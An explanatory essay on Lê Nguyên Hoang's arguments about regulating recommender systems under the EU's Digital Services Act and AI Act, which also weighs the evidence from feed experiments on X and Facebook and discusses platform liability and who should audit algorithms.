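# Lê Nguyên Hoang on AI governance, platform regulation and audits of algorithms

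## Who Lê Nguyên Hoang is and which rules he argues about

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a French mathematician and science communicator who works on the security and governance of artificial intelligence. He teaches at Télécom Paris, an engineering school, and co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit project whose users judge which online videos deserve a wide audience. Much of his public argument concerns recommender systems, which he calls "recommendation AI". This software picks and orders the content each user sees on services such as YouTube, TikTok or Facebook. He wants it to be subject to the law. Two recent European Union laws are relevant: the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which sets the duties of online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk.

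### From applied mathematics to recommender systems

Hoang graduated from the École Polytechnique, near Paris, and took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, where his thesis won an award. He then held research posts at MIT and at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he also worked as a science communicator. His popular work had started earlier. According to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biographical page of his website, he launched Science4All in April 2012 as a place where many researchers would write for the public. Few of his friends did, so he wrote most of it himself and then moved into video. The Science4All YouTube channel has more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights.

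His books also move from mathematics towards the effects of algorithms. The first was *La formule du savoir*, published in English as *The Equation of Knowledge*. He wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, later a co-author on Tournesol, and *Turing à la plage* with the computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui. Hoang and Fourquet (2024) make the case against today's platforms most directly in *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms"). His books also include *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in command").

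Since 2026 Hoang has been an assistant professor at Télécom Paris, in a team that works on cybersecurity and cryptography. According to Télécom Paris, he studies how people can build learning systems together while protecting sensitive data, resisting misuse and keeping track of who influenced the result. He is particularly interested in data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from to make it behave as the attacker wishes. He looks at recommender systems as a security researcher, asking what a hostile and well-funded group could do to them as well as how they perform in normal use.

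Several of his roles give him a stake in the argument. He co-founded Tournesol and is its president, and the project would gain users and influence if the law obliged YouTube to admit outside recommendations. Tournesol makes no profit and publishes its code, so it would gain standing more than money. As a science YouTuber, he would probably also benefit from a ranking that favoured clear teaching over viewing time. Before Télécom Paris, he co-founded and led Calicarpa, a Swiss security company, and such companies may find more customers where the law demands secure AI. Orange's *Ethical AI* page also lists him on the French telecoms group's Data and AI Ethics Council. That tie looks looser, because the council, which Orange set up in 2021 with ten external advisers, only advises the executive committee.

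### What a recommender system does

A large platform holds far more content than anyone could look through, so its software has to select what to show. Most often it ranks items by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, viewing time, shares and replies that the platform can measure.

Suppose a platform's software is choosing which of two videos to put at the top of a user's screen (the figures here are invented). From her past behaviour and that of similar users, it predicts a 5% chance that she will click on a doctor's explanation of vaccine side effects, and six minutes of viewing if she does. For an angry video about a vaccine cover-up, it predicts a 12% chance and five minutes. Expected viewing time is then 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes for the doctor's video and 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 minutes for the cover-up video. The software puts the cover-up video on top because its target is viewing time,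 although nobody at the company wrote a rule in favour of anger or vaccine rumours.

Real systems predict many more signals, weight them against each other and filter the result. Outsiders can seldom see the weights because the companies generally keep their algorithms secret, as Lecourrier.vn's *Ce qu’il faut savoir sur les algorithmes derrière les réseaux sociaux* (2026) notes. The Australian government's plans to act against such algorithms prompted the explainer.

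Hoang told VentureBeat, in an interview from around March 2022, that as a science YouTuber he had quickly become "extremely concerned about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns", and that Tournesol grew out of five years of discussion with colleagues at EPFL. He said that software that maximises retention favours sensational, divisive and angering material even when nobody interferes, and that organised disinformation campaigns also exploit this software, for instance by feeding it false signals of interest. A platform could correct the first problem by changing what it optimises for, but that alone would do little about the second, because fake accounts can imitate approval as easily as clicks.

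A bad product becomes a question of public safety when it affects people who never chose it. Hoang told VentureBeat that everyone has a stake in what recommender systems distribute to other people, whether or not they use social media themselves. In the vaccine example, someone who has never opened the app can still catch a disease from a neighbour who watched a month of cover-up videos and skipped the injection. If Hoang is right, telling unhappy users to switch the app off does not solve the problem.

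It is harder to tell how much of this happens in practice, and the figures in circulation need some care. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Tournesol*, the project's founding paper, that recommendations produced 70% of the billion hours that people spent watching YouTube each day in 2019. The 70% figure comes from a YouTube executive's remark in a 2018 press report, and outsiders could not check it. It also measures how viewers reached a video, not whether the video changed their beliefs. The same paper cites Facebook's removal of six billion fake accounts within a year. That is better evidence for the security half of the complaint, because it at least shows how hard people try to game these systems.

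Hoang and his co-authors concluded from the security problem that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every large AI system in use, including many that do people a lot of good. The group accepted this, writing that there could currently be no safe learning algorithm. Such a broad rule is little help to a regulator who has to decide where to start, but it does explain why their own project began by collecting human judgments, before anyone tried to build a better ranking.

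### Tournesol in outline

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is an open-source platform on which people compare YouTube videos. Hoang and some friends spent a year building it in their spare time and created the non-profit Tournesol Association to support it in April 2021. Users pick two videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. They can also compare the videos on optional criteria such as "reliable and not misleading" or "clear and pedagogical". Software combines everyone's comparisons into a public score for each video. Since September 2023 it has used a procedure called Solidago, which limits what fake accounts can achieve. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in a 2024 version of their paper *Solidago*. The results appear on the project's website, in feeds on the social network Bluesky and, through a browser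 extension, on YouTube's home page. The project is small. Its Firefox extension had 1,707 users in the spring of 2026, not counting Chrome users, and in the VentureBeat interview Hoang named the lack of data as the main limitation "by far".

### The law on platforms

Under European law, a service that merely stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it learns of the material, it must quickly remove it or block access. This hosting exemption dates from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 6 of the DSA. Article 8 adds that no authority may impose a general duty to monitor everything users post. The reason for these rules is that a platform liable for every post from the moment of upload would have to check millions of items a day in advance, and would presumably delete anything doubtful.

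The lawmakers of 2000 had storage in mind. Ranking is different because the user uploads the cover-up video, but the platform's software shows it to a million people who did not ask for it. The legal question closest to Hoang's concerns is whether a platform that does this still "merely stores" the video. A clear answer would settle only part of the matter, because the exemption concerns illegal content and most sensational or divisive videos are legal.

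For harms of that broader kind the DSA has a separate set of duties. They fall on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or roughly a tenth of the population, and on search engines of the same size. Article 34 obliges these companies to assess, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, the "systemic risks" that their services create. The article names four groups of risk:

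- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

The assessment must cover the design of the recommender system. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks found, such as testing and adapting the recommender system. In the vaccine case, a platform might have to examine whether its ranking spreads health rumours and, if so, change the weights. It would not automatically owe anything to a person who fell ill. The DSA also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking in their terms and conditions, and very large platforms must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling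 the user. Other articles provide for yearly independent audits and researchers' access to data.

The platform writes the assessment and chooses the measures, so much depends on who checks them. The European Commission alone enforces the special duties of very large platforms, but it shares enforcement of the general rules with national regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

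### Where the AI Act comes in

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose, whatever the size of the company behind them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on loans, are legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, so that people know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which carries no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

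Ranking posts or videos on a social network is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large platforms in 2023, but the final text left them out. The act's ban on manipulation could cover a recommender system, but it applies only to purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm or are likely to. A company that ranks by viewing time will reply that it had no such purpose. The DSA is therefore the more relevant law for most of Hoang's concerns. VentureBeat reported his view that the manipulation clause in the draft AI Act did not go far enough, but that was about two years before the final text, so he was not judging the current act or the changes of 2026.

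The AI Act depends on technical standards that turn its general requirements into ones engineers can test, and the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, in its October 2026 update, gives the delay as one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules; by then the bodies had published one harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records the final vote on the amendment, in June 2026, as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July, and the law firm Cobalt says it entered into force on 27 July. The timetable is now as follows.

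| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
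| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products |

The amendment delayed the rules on hiring, exams and credit by sixteen months from the original act's date of August 2026. It did not change the DSA's duties on recommender systems.

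Hoang wants more than these laws now provide. He thinks a platform should be responsible for what its software recommends, as distinct from what its users upload, a theme he took up in a February 2026 column. He also thinks people outside the company should be able to check how the software behaves, and complained to VentureBeat that today's algorithms are "neither audited nor auditable by external entities". He and his co-authors at Tournesol argue that the public should help decide what such software recommends.

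## Should platforms answer for what their algorithms recommend?

In his February 2026 column, *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, Hoang argues that platforms should answer for what their algorithms recommend. He says a platform that ranks posts does much more than host them, and that its choices have large effects users do not notice. The company earns advertising income from whatever holds attention. Because it also keeps the most incriminating data to itself, he thinks regulators should adopt "a radically more accusatory tone".

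According to the publisher's summary, Hoang and Fourquet's earlier book, *La dictature des algorithmes*, blames compulsive use, mass cyberbullying, political polarisation and calls to hatred on algorithms that rank content to capture attention. The book also objects that multinationals or authoritarian states control the software. It proposes a "democratic digital transition", in which societies design more democratic algorithms. The column adds the demand that the present owners answer for the algorithms they already run.

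Hoang's account of the companies' motive has changed. In a 2019 interview excerpted in lyonelkaufmann.ch's *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole* (2019), he said that companies like Instagram no longer pursued profit, but attention. By 2026 he saw money as central, and it is also a large part of why he worries more about recommender systems than about chatbots. The column compares OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2025, $12 billion, with Meta's $201 billion (the English version mistakenly gives both figures in pounds). Chatbot companies' income has since grown several-fold, so the tenfold gap he describes between the two markets is out of date. His point about reach is less dated. He counts 3 billion users of recommender systems, and a feed starts selecting content for them as soon as they open the app, whereas a chatbot responds only when asked.

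### Is recommending the platform's own act?

The French National Assembly came close to writing Hoang's principle into law on 26 January 2026, when it passed a bill to protect minors on social networks (Sénat, *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs*, 2026). Under Article 1 bis, a network that suggests or ranks users' posts acts as their publisher, and a court may hold it liable as one, alongside the author. The article applies only where the account is identifiably a minor's and the ranking relies on profiling. Hoang quotes the sentence on publisher liability without those two limits, although he says that the bill concerns minors.

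Some deputies proposed a milder amendment, which appears in the records of the Assemblée nationale. It required platforms to take proportionate measures against promoting plainly illegal or harmful content to minors. A platform that failed to do so could be liable for its ranking choices without being treated as a publisher. The Assembly chose the stronger wording, but the Sénat, the upper house, deleted the whole article on 31 March.

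Even the stronger wording would have addressed only a small part of what troubles Hoang, because publishers too are liable only for content that breaks the law. A platform would not be liable for an angry but lawful video about a vaccine cover-up, no matter how many teenagers it recommended the video to.

EU law also leaves national parliaments little room to narrow the hosting exemption, because the exemption comes from an EU regulation. In a 2021 copyright case against YouTube, decided under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that recommending videos based on users' profiles does not by itself give a platform specific knowledge of illegal content. A platform can therefore rank content and still qualify for the exemption as a host.

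Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American platforms broader hosting protection than European law does. Enssib's *Éditeur ou hébergeur* recounts that the US Supreme Court left that protection in place in two cases over terrorist content that YouTube's and Twitter's algorithms had suggested. In the Los Angeles case that Hoang cites, the plaintiff, a woman of 20, therefore attacked the design of the apps rather than any particular post. TikTok and Snapchat settled with her before the trial, according to *Is social media addictive?* by Quynh Hoang (2026), a marketing scholar at the University of Leicester.

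A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). It was the first US jury to hold major social media companies liable on this ground. The sum equals about sixteen minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the verdict matters mainly for the suits that may follow. It also supports Hoang's basic distinction, since the jury held the companies responsible for something they had built. But the case covered the apps' design as a whole, and the verdict does not settle how much of the harm came from the ranking.

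### What the experiments measured

Hoang draws his evidence of large, unnoticed effects mainly from two field experiments. The newer one ran on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it in November 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues describe the method in their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post that showed at least four counted as hostile.

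The team ran two parallel randomised trials, and 1,256 people finished. In one, with 727 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, cutting their exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 participants, it added about eleven hostile posts a day to treated users' feeds, raising their exposure by 23%. Each trial had a control group whose feed order was unaltered. After three days of observation and seven of treatment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

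| Change to the feed | Difference from control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer | 0.15 to 4.06 warmer |
| More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder | 0.17 to 4.79 colder |

Hoang calls the impact "monumental" and repeats the researchers' comparison with three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison is accurate, but it makes two points on a hundred-point scale sound like a lot because national averages move slowly. Both intervals also come close to zero. Anger and sadness shifted by roughly four to five points while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions at the end. They took their last measurement the day after the treatment stopped. A one-week experiment cannot show whether the effect builds up over years of use, which could make it very large, or whether people get used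 to their feeds, in which case it could stay at two points.

The experiment better supports Hoang's view that people don't notice changes to their feeds. About 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

His older example is a Facebook experiment. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the feeds of 689,003 people were altered for a week in January 2012. The software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

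Hoang misreads the paper when he writes that the loss of emotional posts reduced users' activity by "approximately 5 standard deviations". The paper gives z-scores of −4.78 and −7.219 for the number of words people wrote. A z-score is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate and shrinks as the sample grows. It therefore shows how confident one can be that an effect exists, not how big it is. In a simple comparison of two groups of 155,000 people, about the size of those here, a difference of only 0.018 standard deviations produces a z-score of 5.

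The drops were modest. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. The smaller drop had the larger z-score. The emotional content of what people wrote changed even less. When they saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of all words, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer later put it at one fewer emotional word per thousand, in a Facebook post that the Pew Research Center quotes.

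The paper defends its small effects on the grounds that they add up across a huge network, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is fair, and it would have supported Hoang's argument better than the five standard deviations. Facebook also made these changes without asking users. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern because the company may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

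Other large experiments have found little effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and, in a separate Facebook experiment, showed users less from like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that neither change measurably affected polarisation or political attitudes. The timing weakens those results somewhat. Szymielewicz writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that Facebook had made dozens of temporary changes to its feed that year to slow inflammatory content, so the control groups may have seen a milder feed than usual.

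A February 2026 *Nature* paper by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya may explain part of the disagreement. In 2023 the researchers assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards more conservative positions on several issues, while switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties. Taken together, the experiments make it hard to argue that ranking has no effect, but Hoang's "monumental" goes too far because the measured effects are small or depend on the platform and the outcome.

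The column also cites more serious harms, including Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and interference through TikTok in Romania's cancelled 2024 election. The evidence for these comes mostly from investigations, testimony and leaked documents, which can show that a company knew of a danger even when they cannot measure its effect. Hoang's correlations are weaker evidence. Youth depression, war deaths and the decline of liberal democracy all worsened around 2012, when social media became widespread, but a few large wars account for most of the deaths, and those wars could have started without recommender systems.

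### Does harm pay?

Hoang infers from the Facebook study that platforms will recommend extremely emotional content because it keeps people active. The study partly supports this, since a company funded by advertising would care about a 3% drop in posting. It also suggests that positive posts are worth more to the company than negative ones, because activity fell further when the positive posts disappeared.

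In the X experiment, pushing hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts overall drew more engagement than other posts, so Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably still amplifies the hostile ones. They acknowledge that a larger study might detect a small loss for the platform. If the loss is small, the economic part of Hoang's argument is weaker, but the case for regulation is stronger, because a company can hardly call a change unreasonable when it loses so little by it.

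### Whether the AI Act already bans such feeds

Hoang connects the experiment with Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation, because the participants on X did not notice the re-ordering. He relies on the article's wording about "subliminal techniques", which does not require proof of purpose, unlike the wording about manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if several conditions are all met.

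| Condition | Applied to a feed that ranks by engagement |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Very probably met, since the software learns from behaviour and infers what to show |
| The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Doubtful: users see the posts but not the reasons for their order |
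| The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group | Arguable for compulsive scrolling; the X experiment found a change in feelings |
| This happens by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Unproven; neither of Hoang's two experiments tested it |
| They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Needs a comparison with a different feed |
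| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others | Plausible for a vulnerable teenager, but not on the strength of two degrees of warmth |

The act's preamble gives sounds and images that people cannot perceive as examples of subliminal stimuli. A visible post whose position is unexplained fits these examples poorly, although the preamble also refers more broadly to techniques people are not consciously aware of. Even if a court accepted Hoang's reading, the conditions about decisions and harm would still have to be met. Hoang acknowledges in the column that the article contains other conditions. He writes that the *Science* study is "certainly not enough to conclude that recommendation AI should be banned", and uses it to argue about which investigations should come first.

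### The case against TikTok

The DSA requires less proof. The Commission has to show that a very large platform assessed a systemic risk badly or did too little about it, without having to trace a particular decision or injury to the feed.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission's preliminary view was that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to change its basic design, for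 example by adapting the recommender system and phasing out infinite scroll. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Hoang greeted this as the first time a democratic institution had taken on an algorithm that controls the flow of information. By the Commission's own account, that came about nine months later. In February the recommender system was one feature among several. The Commission then issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the feed itself on 6 November. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the November findings concern the repeated recommendation of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have already watched some. Officials described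 the findings as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). They added that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. The findings are still preliminary, and TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

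The law firm Slaughter and May asks how a platform can comply and still pursue its legitimate aim of attracting users. The question is reasonable, because a good television series also keeps people up at night. The Commission's best answer is the signs of compulsive use that it accuses TikTok of ignoring. A company can at least measure these as well as total viewing time, although the DSA does not specify how much night-time use is too much.

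### What liability could do to speech

A platform that is liable for its recommendations has good reason to avoid recommending lawful videos that carry even a small legal risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that recommending a reporter's video about a businessman with aggressive lawyers earns the platform €2 in advertising. The platform's lawyers estimate a one in a thousand chance that a court will find the video defamatory, which would cost the platform €10,000. The expected loss of €10 exceeds the €2 it earns, so the platform stops recommending the video, even though 999 in a thousand such videos are lawful.

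Hoang's distinction between hosting and recommending weakens this objection. The platform can stop promoting the video but leave it online, where people can still find it through subscriptions and search engines. But an author who depends on recommendations may lose most of her audience that way. Rules on design carry less of this danger because they do not penalize the platform for any single video. Some danger remains, since a platform could avoid being accused of creating "rabbit holes" by demoting everything about depression, including advice from people who recovered.

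French judges have already blocked one measure for minors on grounds of free expression. The bill that once contained Article 1 bis became best known for its ban on social networks for children under 15. Deputies challenged Article 1 of the finished law, which contained the ban (Conseil constitutionnel, 2026). The court struck that article down on 14 August (Boursorama, *France*, 2026), finding a "disproportionate" infringement of freedom of expression (RTL, *Une "atteinte disproportionnée" à la liberté d'expression*, 2026). President Macron then asked his prime minister for a legally sturdier text (Satellifacts, *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux -15 ans*, 2026). The ruling does not rule out publisher liability, because barring children from a service restricts speech far more than making its owner answer for the ranking. A future version would still have to restrict no more speech than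 necessary.

In the United States, platforms can claim that ranking is their own speech. The law professor Matthew Lawrence, in The Regulatory Review's *The Regulation of Addiction*, describes regulators struggling to balance companies' First Amendment rights with users' freedom from addiction. The Supreme Court partly sided with the companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the majority treated a feed that applies the platform's own content standards as expression. It left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online, and a feed that ranks purely by predicted viewing time looks much more like one of these.

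The claim can also backfire. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not cover them, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's content. On that reasoning, a company that wins constitutional protection for its ranking loses Section 230 immunity for that ranking. This is close to Hoang's view that recommending is something the platform does itself. His column does not discuss these cases or answer the worry about lawful speech.

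## Who should be able to audit algorithms, and what an audit can show

Before a court or regulator can hold a platform responsible for its recommendations, someone has to show what the algorithm did, but the platform holds most of the evidence. In his February 2026 column, Hoang argues that scientists who say "not proven" should also mention that the companies' deliberate secrecy contributes to the lack of proof. He considers an account of the science that omits this problematic and "perhaps even irresponsible".

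### What secrecy can prove

Hoang starts with the makers of tobacco, oil, sugar, pesticides and PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals). Their internal documents later revealed that they had sometimes concluded their products were harmful decades before outside researchers did. For social media, he points to the Facebook Files, which former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. On one slide, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In another document, staff passed on complaints from European political parties that a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts had pushed them to write more negative ones.

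The one-in-three figure is weak evidence of how much harm Instagram did. It came from surveys in which girls who already felt bad about their bodies judged the app's effect on them. Facebook replied that on eleven of the twelve problems in one survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Neither figure has a comparison group.

Hoang also argues that the companies have enormous influence over academic research. He cites *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 study in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. That shows a widespread conflict of interest, but not that anyone changed a result. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI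 Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which Hoang co-wrote, gives a more direct example of influence, reporting that Google's approval system delayed the paper itself for a long time because one of its eight authors had a second affiliation.

The more likely a study was to detect any harm, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a platform harms its teenage users, and that studies never report harm where there is none (the figures are invented). If researchers have full data and would detect a real harm 90% of the time, a study that finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they have very little data and would detect it 20% of the time, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

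Hoang is right that "not proven" means little when researchers cannot see the data. But even the poor study slightly lowers the estimate. Secrecy could raise it only if hiding data were itself a sign of guilt, and companies have other reasons to hide data, such as competitors, lawsuits and privacy law. The secrecy is also incomplete, since researchers used a browser extension to re-order feeds on X.

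### Who has to prove what

Hoang complains that today's algorithms are neither audited nor auditable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose, more specifically, that regulators should presume large AI models break the law until their developers show otherwise. They say mature industries such as aircraft, medicines and food already work this way. A developer would need a certificate from "powerful, well-funded and independent regulatory agencies" before selling a model. The proposal covers sophisticated recommender systems as well as chatbots. Neither the paper nor Hoang's column specifies how much code and data the certifiers would see, or how often they would repeat the check on a system that keeps changing.

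*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the choice of presumption as a choice between two statistical tests. Suppose the law allowed self-harm videos to make up at most 1% of what a platform recommends to teenagers, and an auditor found 8 in a random sample of 1,000 (again with invented figures). The observed rate is 0.8%, but the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.4%. The platform therefore passes if the auditor has to prove a violation, but fails if the platform has to prove compliance.

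The platform could easily settle the matter by supplying 10,000 recommendations. If 80 of them were self-harm videos, the upper limit would fall to about 0.96% and the platform would pass. An outside researcher may have no way to get the other 9,000. This difference in access is the best argument for shifting the burden of proof to the platform. The eight authors argue similarly that civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise or data to prove a violation. But shifting the burden would also keep some harmless systems off the market because their owners could not yet prove them harmless.

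Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The reversal of the burden of production in digital regulation* (2025) separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading a court. The DSA already makes very large platforms produce risk assessments, audit reports and data, but the Commission still has to prove that they broke the rules. This middle course gives Hoang part of what he wants without treating every feed as illegal.

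### What European law provides

European law has several kinds of check, and none of them matches the certificate that Hoang and his co-authors want.

| Check | Who carries it out | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit (Article 37) | A firm that the platform hires and pays | Every year, after release | The platform's internal data and premises |
| DSA data access (Article 40) | Independent researchers; a national regulator vets those who want internal data | After release | Data needed to study systemic risks in the EU |
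| AI Act conformity assessment | Usually the developer; an outside body for some systems | Before release | The developer's own system and documents |
| Certificate that El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose | Independent public agencies | Before release | Not specified |

Article 37 tries to keep the paid auditors honest. They may not have sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months, and they may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. If they find fault, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow their recommendations or why it will not. It must also publish the report, although it may remove confidential parts. The first reports came out in autumn 2024. Most platforms have hired one of the "big four" firms that dominate the auditing industry, according to Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, in *Who speaks and who is heard?*

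The AI Act requires a check before release, as Hoang and his co-authors want, but lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A developer who follows the official technical standards is also presumed to comply with the act, which is nearly the opposite of what the eight authors ask for. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) add in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that the act gives researchers and civil society no right to data. They want lawmakers to amend the act.

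For recommender systems, which the AI Act does not class as high-risk, Article 40 of the DSA may matter most. In médialab Sciences Po's *Réponse à la consultation publique sur accès aux données des plateformes* (2023), French researchers reported that the platforms' official data services capped the number of results and left out details that anyone could read on the website. The researchers also lacked information on how the recommendation algorithms work and on the order in which YouTube or TikTok presents results.

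Since 29 October 2025, a delegated act (detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law) has let researchers request platforms' internal data. It mentions records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Researchers must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, so how useful the new right is depends on how often regulators agree.

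The Commission began by enforcing the easier kind of access, which is access to public data. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made such data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failing.

### Confidential audits and their critics

Platforms have good reasons to keep some information private. A viewing history can reveal an illness or a political opinion, and competitors could copy a ranking formula that took years to develop. Anyone who knew the exact weights could also design posts and fake accounts to exploit them, which should especially worry Hoang, since he wants to protect recommender systems from organised manipulation. A small team of professionals bound to secrecy can examine all of this without publishing it. Hoang's column does not discuss this trade-off, although Tournesol publishes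 its own code, which suggests that he favours openness.

Critics reply that paid audits easily become a formality. In one version of this, which Hartmann and colleagues call "audit washing", contractors cater to the interests of the clients who pay them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites an outside assessment that Google submitted to American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance on privacy for a period in which several courts had ruled against the company.

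Meta's civil rights audit went wrong in a different way, because nobody could compel the company to follow the auditors' recommendations. The company, then called Facebook, commissioned the audit in 2018. The final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors called for. Under the DSA, the Commission can act on a critical report, but the platform still chooses its auditor, so the law addresses this weakness better than the first.

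Outside groups could act as a check on the auditors if they had the means. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin brought together 14 researchers, activists, journalists and others in Paris in April 2025 and held 21 interviews. Participants described shortages of money and of contacts in Brussels. They found lobbying the platforms the least useful way to influence how systemic risks are handled, and many thought lawsuits were among the most promising. The group was small and hand-picked, but its experience fits the claim that civil society is badly placed to carry the burden of proof.

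### What outsiders can measure

Researchers without internal data can imitate users. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated TikTok accounts that lingered on videos about chosen subjects, such as thinness. TikTok soon showed them many more videos on those subjects, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) recounts. Testers can control exactly what a bot does, but they cannot learn from it how many real people behave that way.

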